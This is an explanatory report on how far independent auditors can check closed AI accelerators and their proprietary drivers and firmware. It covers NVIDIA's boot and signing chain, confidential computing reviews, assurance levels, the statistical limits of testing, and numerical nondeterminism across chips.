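# Auditing closed AI chips and their proprietary software

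## The parts of an accelerator system and which of them are closed

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of NVIDIA and AMD and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). An AI program uses an accelerator through a software stack made up of a framework, libraries, a compiler, drivers, and firmware (software that runs on small control processors inside the accelerator). Some of these parts have public source code, but many are closed, and only the manufacturer fully knows how they work.

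Closed parts are a problem for AI assurance, which means giving others justified confidence, through evidence they can check, that an AI system has the properties its makers claim. These may include keeping users' data private, computing correctly, and having no built-in back doors. An assessor who can't examine the closed parts can give others less confidence that such claims are true.

WhatsApp's message summaries show how far an assessor can get. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner Meta cannot normally read them, but a language model that summarizes them on a server needs them in plain text. Meta chose to run the model on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs using confidential computing, which keeps the work in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Meta promised in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp*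 (2025) that independent researchers would be able to verify the design continuously. It also hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes that review, which took 115 person-days, most of them spent reading source code. The reviewers reported 21 findings, and Meta had fixed 16 of them by the end. Trail of Bits reviewed the same system separately and found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

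NCC Group's review did not cover the chips themselves or AMD's and NVIDIA's services, including how the two companies manage their keys. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that the details of how an NVIDIA GPU proves its identity "are not publicly documented", and that the check uses an NVIDIA software kit that ultimately relies on NVIDIA's cloud servers. They also judge that the system's enforceable guarantees rest mainly on the AMD and NVIDIA technology, which they call relatively recent, with an imperfect track record. They considered their access sufficient for high confidence in the service, but that confidence depends on the assumption that the chips can be trusted.

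### One multiplication, from framework to silicon

Most of what a large language model does is multiply matrices. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, cite workload analyses that put the share at over 90% of the model's floating-point operations. To multiply a matrix $A$ with $k$ columns by a matrix $B$ with $k$ rows, the chip computes every cell of the result as

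$$c_{ij} = \sum_{l=1}^{k} a_{il}\, b_{lj}.$$

For two matrices of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns that comes to about 69 billion multiplications. In the AI program it is one line.

The framework, for instance PyTorch or JAX, reads that line, checks that the two matrices fit together and looks for a routine that can multiply them on the chip. It usually finds one in a numerical library, a collection of routines that the chip's manufacturer has tuned for particular matrix sizes and number formats. Programmers write these routines as human-readable source code. A compiler then translates the code, either in advance or while the program runs, into a binary, the machine instructions that the chip executes. Recovering source code from a binary is slow and incomplete, because the binary lacks the programmer's comments and most of the original names and structure. An auditor can still study a binary,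 but this takes far longer than reading the source, and the conclusions are less certain.

The driver comes next and has two parts. The user-mode driver runs inside the application and packs the routine and the memory addresses of the matrices into commands for the chip. The kernel-mode driver is part of the operating system's core and has privileges that ordinary programs lack. It reserves memory on the accelerator, controls which program may use it, and gives the chip its firmware when the machine starts. The firmware does much of its work before any multiplication begins. It initializes the chip and then continues to manage the chip's resources.

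The matrices are stored in high-bandwidth memory inside the accelerator's package. Tensor cores, which are circuits specialized for small matrix products, multiply them block by block and add up the partial sums, and the finished matrix goes back to memory. A fault or a deliberate change at any of these levels could alter the result without changing the line in the AI program.

### What NVIDIA publishes

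PyTorch and JAX are open source, but nearly everything below them that NVIDIA supplies to applications is closed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, lists both the user-mode driver and the runtime for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, as closed source. In the developer-forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, NVIDIA recommends a proprietary user-mode driver on top of open kernel modules for production. The toolkit covered by NVIDIA's *EULA* for release 13.0 includes programming guides, manuals and descriptions of how to call each function, which explain how to use the routines but not how they work inside. An earlier edition of the licence (NVIDIA, 2020) forbade users to decompile or disassemble any portion of the kit.

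The kernel-mode driver is the main exception. With every driver release, NVIDIA publishes the source of its open kernel modules under the MIT and GPLv2 licences. These are the only kernel modules it offers for Blackwell, the GPU generation after Hopper, and everything later. Its confidential computing also works only with the open modules. According to the project's description, as reproduced in SourceForge's *NVIDIA Linux Open GPU Kernel Module*, the open modules share a code base with NVIDIA's proprietary drivers, and NVIDIA processes the code before publishing it, so outsiders read an edited version. The standard installer also supplies the open modules already compiled, so anyone who wants to run exactly the code they have read must build it themselves from the source of the same release.

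The open driver's source code also covers only part of the driver's work. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*, from a 2026 driver release, a processor on the GPU now handles initialization and management tasks that the driver traditionally performed on the host computer. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes NVIDIA's explanation that the driver has one portion for the host and another for the GPU. The GPU portion comes only as a binary, so an auditor can read the source code that sends requests from the host but not the source code that handles them on the GPU.

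Three control processors matter most here:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware that loads after it.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) initializes the chip and manages its resources. It deals only with the kernel-mode driver.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) decrypts and verifies data that arrives from the host.

Public accounts disagree about how the FSP and SEC2 share the remaining work. Gu and colleagues found a 2023 conference talk in which the FSP switches on the confidential mode, and NVIDIA patents in which SEC2 does. They also infer from the driver's code that the GSP can start through SEC2 on Blackwell, whereas the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a boot sequence for Hopper and Blackwell that does not involve SEC2. Both boot descriptions could be true of different configurations. Gu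 and colleagues argue that the division of work does not affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. It would matter more to someone trying to trace a fault to the component that caused it.

### Hashes, signatures and specifications

An NVIDIA data-centre GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-384, which NVIDIA uses at this point, produces 384 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct two files with the same hash. Two people can therefore check whether their files are identical by comparing the hashes.

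A digital signature adds the question of who issued the file. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. In RSA, the scheme in this boot process, the public key is a pair of numbers $(n, e)$ and the secret is a number $d$. Leaving aside some padding, the signer takes the hash $h$ of the file and computes

$$s = h^{d} \bmod n,$$

and anybody can then verify that $s^{e} \bmod n = h$. Producing a valid $s$ without knowing $d$ is infeasible.

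The Linux kernel documentation describes how firmware starts on Hopper and Blackwell, in a text that the kernel change log credits to an NVIDIA engineer and dates to June 2026. The FSP starts from code in read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power. The driver then sends it a message with the location of the next firmware, its SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a signature. If the signature matches the key and the hash, the FSP starts that firmware, which then authenticates and launches the GSP's main program. The documentation does not explain how the chip checks that the key comes from NVIDIA, but some check must exist, because anyone can generate a key pair and sign firmware with it.

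This protects the GPU's owner against tampered firmware. It also prevents auditors from loading firmware with extra logging to watch what the chip does, unless NVIDIA signs it.

A valid signature shows that a file comes from the holder of the key and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but the file may still be bad. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the WhatsApp system accepted a signed record for a server image without checking the record's age. An attacker could have kept using an old image with known vulnerabilities indefinitely, with valid signatures throughout. The records now carry a timestamp.

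To call a result wrong, an auditor also needs a specification, a document that states what a part should do precisely enough to test the part against it. AMD publishes one for the confidential mode of its server processors, and Bakos Lang and colleagues used it to check Meta's implementation. AMD's specification has gaps, such as how a processor derives its signing key, which outsiders worked out by reverse engineering in 2021. The reviewers had much less documentation to work from for NVIDIA's GPUs. Documentation is also lacking for the chip's control registers, the small storage cells through which software configures the hardware and reads its state. Gu and colleagues describe the register specifications as proprietary, with only a limited number of fields visible in NVIDIA's open code. An outsider can therefore read a number from a register and have no way to tell whether it is right.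 NVIDIA puts some hardware documentation on GitHub, but the company, replying in *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, calls its help to independent driver developers "pretty modest".

### The map in late 2026

OSNews' *NVIDIA transitioning to official open source Linux GPU kernel driver* reports that AMD had already been working on open-source drivers for more than a decade when NVIDIA opened its kernel modules in 2022. However, Monfared and colleagues describe the firmware of current commercial GPUs in general as vendor-signed and closed-source.

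Google's TPU is a proprietary chip that Google also operates. NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing a service that runs on TPUs and processes requests from users' phones (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*). In a statement printed in the review, Google lists its machine-learning software as open to public inspection, with a link to JAX, and says it publishes hashes of the binaries that the service's servers run. Anyone who has one of these binaries can use the hashes to confirm that it is the listed one, but not to learn what it does.

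| Part | What outsiders can get | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Framework (PyTorch, JAX) | Source code | Little or nothing |
| NVIDIA: numerical libraries and compiler tools | Binaries, manuals, descriptions of each function | Source code of most parts |
| NVIDIA: CUDA runtime and user-mode driver | Binaries, manuals | Source code |
| NVIDIA: kernel-mode driver | Source code | The unprocessed code base behind the published version |
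| NVIDIA: firmware for the FSP, GSP and SEC2 | Signed binaries for the GSP, an outline of the boot sequence | Source code, the exact division of work |
| NVIDIA: circuits, registers and memory | Overviews, patents, some interface documentation | Circuit design, the meaning of most registers |
| AMD GPUs | Driver source code | Firmware source code |
| Google TPUs | JAX source code, hashes of one service's server binaries | Chip design |

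Anderson and colleagues spell out a consequence of the last row: a chip that runs a model has to see the data it works on, so whoever designs and builds the chip can still add a channel that leaks the data. Cryptographic methods such as homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, could avoid this in principle. Anderson and colleagues consider them hopeless for now, because AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle. They conclude that users have to trust the hardware vendor. Google likewise presents the outside audit as a first step, with deeper independent verification still on its roadmap.

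### Who needs the evidence

In the WhatsApp review, Bakos Lang and colleagues asked for clarity about which materials are public, which are available under a specific agreement, and which nobody outside can get. Which category a document falls into depends a good deal on who is asking. The consultants worked for Meta, not NVIDIA, and Meta gave them its code and made staff available to answer questions.

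An AI developer that buys accelerators in very large numbers can bargain with the chipmaker and may obtain documents under a non-disclosure agreement. A small developer has to accept the standard licence or not use the product. Cloud customers have even less access, because their contract is normally with the cloud operator, not the chipmaker. They get a virtual machine, perhaps a signed report from the chip about its own state, and whatever certificates the operator chooses to show them.

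Regulators can compel disclosure only where a law gives them that power, and only from companies within their jurisdiction. A safety certifier, such as the body that approves a car's electronics, cannot compel disclosure, but it can withhold its certificate. A carmaker that needs the certificate then has a reason to press its chip supplier for the missing documents. Whether the supplier provides them probably depends on how much the carmaker buys.

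A foreign government may run hospitals or military systems on chips designed in a country it does not fully trust. It therefore puts little faith in the vendor's assurances and would worry more about a hidden function than an ordinary defect. It can refuse to buy the chips or bar them from its market, but it has no authority over design files held in the vendor's home country, and the vendor's own government may not want it to see them.

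## What auditability means, and the argument that closed accelerators lack it

Auditability is the degree to which someone independent of the vendor can obtain and check the evidence for a claim about a component. A buyer who cannot see a chip's design files may still have other evidence, such as test results, a certificate, or a signed report from the chip about its own state. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), a book chapter, defines auditability slightly differently, as the design features of a system, and the technical and organizational processes behind it, that make auditing possible. An accelerator might have every feature an auditor needs, such as a mode that traces each step of the firmware, while the vendor lets nobody else switch that mode on. It could count as auditable by the chapter's definition, but it would not be auditable for a hospital or a regulator.

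In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an audit as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organization's records, technologies and claims, meant to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organization meets a standard.

Four related terms are easy to confuse with auditability:

- Transparency means publishing information. NVIDIA is transparent about the source code of its kernel-mode driver, but not about that of its firmware.
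- Attestation is a signed report from a chip on which hardware, firmware and settings are in use. It can show a cloud customer that a GPU runs a particular firmware version, though not that this version is free of bugs.
- Certification means that an assessor examines a product against a standard and issues a certificate. A carmaker that buys a certified chip gets the assessor's conclusion, usually without the evidence behind it.
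- Testing means running a part and checking the results. A tester can multiply two matrices on a GPU, repeat the multiplication on a different make of processor and compare. This finds errors only in the multiplications that the tester tried.

An auditor can use all four as evidence. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone is not enough for the most capable AI systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret.

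### Three aims and five levels of access

An audit of a component may try to establish its identity, its correctness, or the absence of hidden functions. Identity means that the component is what the vendor claims, for example that the chip in the server is the model on the invoice and runs the firmware the vendor released. A component is correct if it does what its specification requires. It has no hidden functions if it does nothing else, such as copying data to an outsider when it receives a secret signal.

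Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. A genuine chip can have a design error, and a chip that multiplies correctly can still leak data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not yet been formally peer reviewed, lists as an open problem how to check whether a scan of a chip's layout matches the code in which engineers described the circuit. A match would establish the chip's identity, but it would not reveal a back door that somebody had put into the code, because the layout would contain the back door too.

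The importance of ruling out hidden functions depends on who might have added them. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), hardware back doors are not necessarily a concern in most security situations, but they are highly relevant when rival states check each other's compliance. Those states would need confidence in every company along the supply chain, including NVIDIA, its manufacturer TSMC and the memory maker Micron.

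Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, sort access to AI models into four levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals. "De facto white-box" access lets the evaluator run any analysis without taking a copy of the model, and white-box access is unrestricted. A similar scale works for accelerators, where each level adds to the one before:

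| What the auditor has | Identity | Correctness | Absence of hidden functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests from outside | Hints, for example from rounding or timing | Errors in the cases tried | Almost nothing |
| Documentation | Reference values to compare with the chip's reports | A standard by which to call a result wrong | Little, beyond undocumented features that turn up by chance |
| Source code under confidentiality | Little, as the installed binary may come from other code | Mistakes in the software's logic | Hidden functions in the code on display |
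| Source code with the means to rebuild it | Proof that the installed binary comes from this code | Findings about the code now apply to the binary | Good evidence for software and firmware, if the compiler is sound |
| Chip design with samples of the chip | A comparison of the samples with the design | Simulation and mathematical proof for parts of the circuit | The best evidence available, but only for the parts and samples examined |

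Auditors need to be able to rebuild firmware as well as read its source code, because a vendor could show them one version and ship another, by mistake or on purpose. An auditor who can compile the source into an identical binary can check for this by comparing its hash with that of the installed firmware. This check doesn't cover the chip's circuits. Taking a chip apart to inspect them destroys it, so the chips that go into service are always ones that nobody has opened.

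Auditors who have access to a complete design may still examine only part of it. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) uses the open-source accelerator NVDLA as its case study, but deliberately limits the analysis to the module through which configuration requests enter, and looks at whether unauthorized requests could get past it. An audit report on an open chip should therefore name the parts that the auditors examined.

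### The argument and the objections to it

The argument that closed accelerators lack auditability has four premises:

1. An assurance claim concerns the deployed system, not only the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training.
2. The accelerator and its software can change what that system does.
3. The people who must judge the claim cannot inspect these parts or compare them with a full specification.
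4. Tests of the whole system do not make up for this.

Part of the claim therefore depends on statements from the vendor. The argument is only that outsiders can't check these statements. They may well be true, and for many purposes they are good enough.

A hospital that buys an AI system to read scans cares about the whole system it will use, including the chip. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) count infrastructure such as compilers as part of an AI system. Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" to mean wrongly judging a whole system by one part of it. One of their examples is configuration drift, where the model stays the same after the audit but its surroundings change, including prompts, filters and the routing of queries between models. They don't mention drivers or firmware, but the same reasoning applies to both.

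Evaluators send prompts to a model running on an actual chip, so the chip and its driver contribute to every score. A hardware defect that often spoils answers should therefore already be visible in the scores. However, the evaluated installation may not be the deployed one. A developer can test a model on one type of accelerator and serve customers from another, or update the driver a week later. Reuel and colleagues list as an open question how anyone could verify that the audited version is the one in use. Some claims also concern things that never appear in the answers. For example, a system that reads scans accurately may still leak patients' data.

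The accelerator and its software can change a system's output through rounding alone. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, studied two widely used programs for running language models. Their results were identical to the last bit under identical conditions but changed when the conditions did. The accumulated rounding errors can therefore serve as a signature of the hardware and software that produced an answer. Faulty circuits and compromised firmware can do much more damage than rounding.

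Rewording a question or drawing another random sample from a language model can change its answer far more than a rounding error usually does. Rounding errors are therefore probably unimportant for claims about averages, such as that a model answers 85% of exam questions correctly. They matter for claims that something never happens, such as one customer's records reaching another customer, because a single case refutes such a claim, however unpredictable the system is otherwise. Some of the unpredictability is also avoidable. Cankaya reproduced outputs bit for bit, even by emulating one NVIDIA GPU on another in software. This required the right information about the original run, and it worked only without atomic operations, in which parallel threads update the same memory cell in an unpredictable order.

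The premise about inspection needs the most qualification. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) noted that tools existed for proving properties of individual GPU programs, but called verifying the complete hardware base an ambitious goal. It asked for an overview of which properties had been verified for which accelerators, under what assumptions, and who could see the evidence. Four years later, Reuel and colleagues judged that the security of confidential computing on AI chips was still unknown because independent testing was lacking.

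Outsiders can reverse engineer closed parts, often well. They have worked out how AMD's processors derive a signing key, and Gu and colleagues pieced together much of NVIDIA's confidential mode from public code and patents. Reuel and colleagues also point to independent tests that found numerous potential vulnerabilities in the confidential computing features of ordinary processors. The argument should therefore claim only that outsiders cannot inspect closed parts completely, or at a reasonable cost, and it still works with that weaker claim. Reverse engineering is good for proving that a flaw exists, but an assurance claim needs grounds for believing that no serious flaw remains, and an unsuccessful search through part of a binary provides few. Reverse engineering also doesn't supply the missing specification, and the next firmware release may make some of the findings obsolete.

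### Ten thousand clean tests

More tests may not make up for incomplete inspection. Tlaie and Farrell doubt that outside testing can capture every output of even the model, because its behaviour varies with the setting in which people use it. The limits of testing for rare hardware faults follow from simple arithmetic.

Suppose that each query fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ tests all succeed is then $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, a tester can rule out any $p$ for which this chance is below 5%. The limit is at

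$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a tester runs ten thousand tests and finds no failures, the failure rate is probably no higher than about 3 in 10,000. A service that answers ten million queries a day could still have 3,000 failures a day at that rate. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the tester would need about 30 million tests without a failure, as many queries as the service answers in three days. The test queries would have to resemble the real ones, and somebody would have to judge whether each answer was right.

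The calculation assumes that failures occur at random. It does not apply to a fault that occurs only when one particular 64-bit value reaches a circuit. Someone who knows that value has to send it only once, but random tests are unlikely to find it among the $2^{64}$ (about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$) possible values. If each test supplies one random value, the chance that 10,000 tests hit the fault is about $5 \times 10^{-16}$. At ten million tests a day, the average wait would be about five billion years. Real queries send many more values through a chip, which improves the odds. With a trillion random values per query, 10,000 tests would have a chance of about 1 in 1,800, but a 128-bit trigger would make the chance negligible again.

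Aircraft and banks have depended on closed chips for decades, and few passengers or account holders worry about the circuit design because the chips have a long record of working. Such a record is useful evidence even though the design is closed. By the same formula, a billion hours of use without a particular failure limits the rate of that failure to about three per billion hours. But the record applies to a particular part in a particular use, and accelerators and their software change often, which makes old records less relevant. A record without failures also gives little evidence about a trigger that nobody has used yet.

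Passengers also rely on more than the record. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people trust aircraft because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around airline safety, though recent crashes had shown that even these were imperfect. Under aviation rules, an organization must seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean that it no longer meets the requirements. Banks reconcile their accounts with one another, which tends to expose a wrong sum in one bank's ledger. An AI summary of a medical file usually has no second version to compare it with. The comparison does show that people can have good reasons to trust a chip they haven't inspected, but so far only some of those reasons apply to AI accelerators.

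### Hardware in proposals for AI audits

Proposals for auditing AI have mostly treated hardware as a tool for checking other things. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues grouped the ways to check AI developers' claims under institutions, software and hardware. Under hardware, they recommended security features for AI accelerators, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and more computing power for academics who want to test companies' claims. At the time, only general-purpose hardware had protected areas for sensitive work. They knew that researchers had broken some of these protected areas, and expected open-source designs to make security claims about such areas easier to analyse.

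By 2024 NVIDIA had built confidential computing into its H100 GPU, and Reuel and colleagues described audits that depend on it. In one scheme, a developer loads an AI system onto protected machines, where an auditor examines it. The machines then issue a certificate for exactly that system, and the certificate is placed in a public registry. Later, a user can request a certificate with every answer and compare it with the registered one. The two won't match if the developer has changed anything. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge obstacles, including the heavy computing overhead and the possibility that developers may update their systems more often than auditors can examine them. They also call for security research on the GPU System Processor, the control processor whose firmware source NVIDIA keeps closed.

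*Attestable Audits* (2025) likewise proposes running safety benchmarks on trusted hardware, so that auditors and users can verify the results without exposing the model or sensitive data. Brundage and colleagues report at least one practical trial of confidential evaluation in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested such evaluations on H100 GPUs, using software from the organization OpenMined, though only on small systems that were not in production. These arrangements reduce how much outsiders must trust the AI developer, but everyone must then trust the chipmaker more.

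Some proposals try to avoid this exchange. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes verification hardware with an open-source design that outsiders could audit for back doors. The related *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also suggests encouraging companies to open existing modules, such as NVIDIA's GPU System Processor. Baker and colleagues regard untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for any check that runs on the AI chip, so they add methods that monitor the chips from outside, using devices that intercept network traffic or measure power use, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes.

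*Frontier AI Auditing* has the most detailed account of where hardware fits into an audit. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- AAL-1 takes from a few weeks to a few months and relies heavily on the company's own statements. They estimate its cost at $300,000 to $600,000.
- AAL-2 takes months, draws mainly on evidence that the auditors gather themselves, and includes a check that the audited system is the deployed one.
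- AAL-3 lasts for years and gives auditors authority to examine any system, process or decision in the company. It still can't detect a compromised hardware supply chain.
- AAL-4 aims to detect deliberate deception even by a well-funded adversary. It adds hardware attestation and destructive testing of hardware samples.

For now the paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-4 as infeasible today and possible by late 2027 at the earliest, assuming large investments soon. An audit at either recommended level would therefore take the accelerator largely on trust. The paper says auditors should cover three areas: AI systems, governance and computing hardware. For hardware, they would check how much a company has, how secure it is, and what the company uses it for, but not whether the chips compute correctly.

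Another problem is that these audits examine the AI developer, but the chip's design belongs to the chipmaker. A developer can open its offices, logs and model weights to an auditor, but it can't hand over firmware source code that it never had. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Not having the source code is an adequate justification, so the auditor couldn't draw an adverse conclusion and would still have no code to read. Destructive testing has the same problem, because an inspector who has taken a chip apart needs a reference to recognize tampering, and the best reference is the chipmaker's design files.

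## Numerical behaviour: why the same model can act differently on different chips

A language model consists of billions of fixed numbers, and copying it to another type of chip changes none of them. Its answers can still change, because the second chip may round differently or add the same numbers in a different order. Three causes of these differences are easy to confuse. A server may process a question together with a varying number of other people's questions, which has little to do with whether the chip or its software is closed. The circuits that multiply matrices may follow rounding rules that the manufacturer hasn't published. Finally, a compiler or library, sometimes a closed one, may contain a mistake.

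### Rounding and the order of addition

Chips store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, as a fraction times a power of two. The fraction has a fixed number of binary digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with the size of the number. The 32-bit format, FP32, stores 23 digits after the binary point. Near 100 million, its neighbouring numbers are 8 apart. If a program adds 1 to 100,000,000, the chip has to round the result to a number it can store, and the nearest one is 100,000,000 again. The order of the steps therefore decides the result:

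$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0, \qquad (100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1.$$

AI models mostly run in shorter formats, which save memory and time but round more coarsely. BF16, a common 16-bit format, stores only 7 digits after the binary point, so the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. If it adds 1 to 0.0016 first, the sum rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds to 1 again. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

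Each cell of a matrix product in a large model is a sum of thousands of terms, and the chip usually divides the work among many parallel units. There are many reasonable ways to divide it, and their results can differ in the last digits. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a short program adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals, all within $10^{-16}$ of the correct total of zero.

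### From a rounding error to a different answer

Such small errors matter because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. With greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, the program picks the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

Yuan and colleagues show two runs of the same model that diverged. In the first, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, so the program picked "know". In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so the program picked "have". The model computes each new token from the text so far, including its own output, so the two runs continued different texts from then on.

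To measure the effect on test scores, they ran four small models in all twelve combinations of GPU type (NVIDIA A100 or L40S), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32 questions). They used greedy decoding throughout. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's score across the twelve combinations, in percentage points, on two mathematics tests. The first two models are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

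| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9.15 figure is large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500, the same model's score varied by about one point. Its text varied far more than its score, with over 90% of its MATH500 answers in BF16 diverging somewhere between settings, against 2.2% in FP32. On AIME'24, the length of its BF16 answers had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

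Averaging over repeated runs removes much of the variation in scores. Yuan and colleagues also let the models pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, which is how most people use them. Across six combinations of GPU count and batch size, the first model's average AIME'24 score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points with 16 such runs and 0.4 points with 64. FP32 would prevent most of the variation, but it doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the model in BF16 and converting each part to FP32 just before use, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32 and was nearly as consistent.

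These numbers don't isolate the effect of the chip, because the twelve settings also differ in GPU count and batch size. In a separate comparison, token probabilities varied slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. Yuan and colleagues suspect differences in the hardware's arithmetic and memory, but did not test this. They also tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

### Batching, which is no secret

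Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

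Thinking Machines Lab argues that many engineers are mostly wrong to explain this by the timing of parallel work. Their explanation, which the lab illustrates with a passage from Yuan and colleagues, is that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds up their results in that order. Adding results in order of arrival requires atomic operations, and a language model normally uses none when answering questions. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time.

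The company traced the cause to batching. A server collects questions that arrive at about the same time and processes them together. If the batch is large enough to keep every core busy, each core computes whole sums by itself. Otherwise, the software splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial sums at the end, which changes the order of addition. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so the same question can get a different answer a minute later. Servers that use ordinary processors or TPUs have the same problem.

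Thinking Machines Lab then wrote routines that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new routines, up from 26, although the company had put little effort into optimizing them.

This cause has very little to do with closed parts. The company used vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, and published its replacement routines. Engineers can't see which order of addition a closed library uses for each batch size, but they can replace the library's routine without knowing that. Customers of an AI service usually can't see the batch size either, but that is due to how the provider runs its servers, not to the chip.

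A fixed order of addition makes answers repeatable on one type of chip, but not across types. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes ReproFuse, a system meant to give identical bits on different GPU architectures. It uses batch-independent routines and restricts all arithmetic to one operation, the fused multiply-add, which a public IEEE standard defines. This excludes the matrix units' own low-precision sums, which no such standard covers.

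### Undocumented arithmetic in the matrix units

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek encountered one of these sums while training its model DeepSeek-V3 on NVIDIA's H800, a Hopper-generation GPU. It did much of the training with 8-bit numbers (FP8) to save time. Engineers commonly add the products of such numbers in FP32 to keep the total accurate, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the H800's tensor cores retained only around 14 bits. In a preliminary test with random matrices and sums of 4,096 terms, the largest relative error was nearly 2%.

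The error arises when the chip adds numbers of very different sizes. Before adding, the circuit lines up the binary points of all the numbers with that of the largest one, and cuts off the digits that stick out too far to the right. DeepSeek's follow-up paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), puts the limit at 13 digits after the binary point. Suppose the running total is 1 and 4,096 more products follow, each equal to $2^{-14}$. The correct total is

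$$1 + 4{,}096 \times 2^{-14} = 1.25.$$

But $2^{-14}$ is too small to represent with 13 digits, so the circuit turns each of these products into zero and the total stays at 1. Real data are rarely this unfavourable.

DeepSeek worked around this by moving the partial sum, after every 128 products, to the GPU's general-purpose units, which add in FP32. In the example, each partial sum would be $2^{-7}$, and the final total would be the correct 1.25. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* still calls this a compromise forced by a "hardware deficiency" and asks chipmakers for higher precision.

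In *MMA-Sim*, Xie, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) set out to recover the rules for all such instructions. They found no public document that specifies each GPU's exact arithmetic, and they treated each GPU as a black box.

To find the order of addition, they built sums from one huge number, its negative, and many copies of a tiny number. While the huge number is in the total, rounding removes every tiny number added to it. Tiny numbers added after the negative cancels the huge number stay in the total, so the result shows how many there were. Repeating the test with the two huge numbers in other positions shows the whole order. To find the precision, they added an ever smaller number to 1 until it no longer had the right effect. To find the rounding rule, they used totals a quarter or three quarters of the way between two numbers the chip can store.

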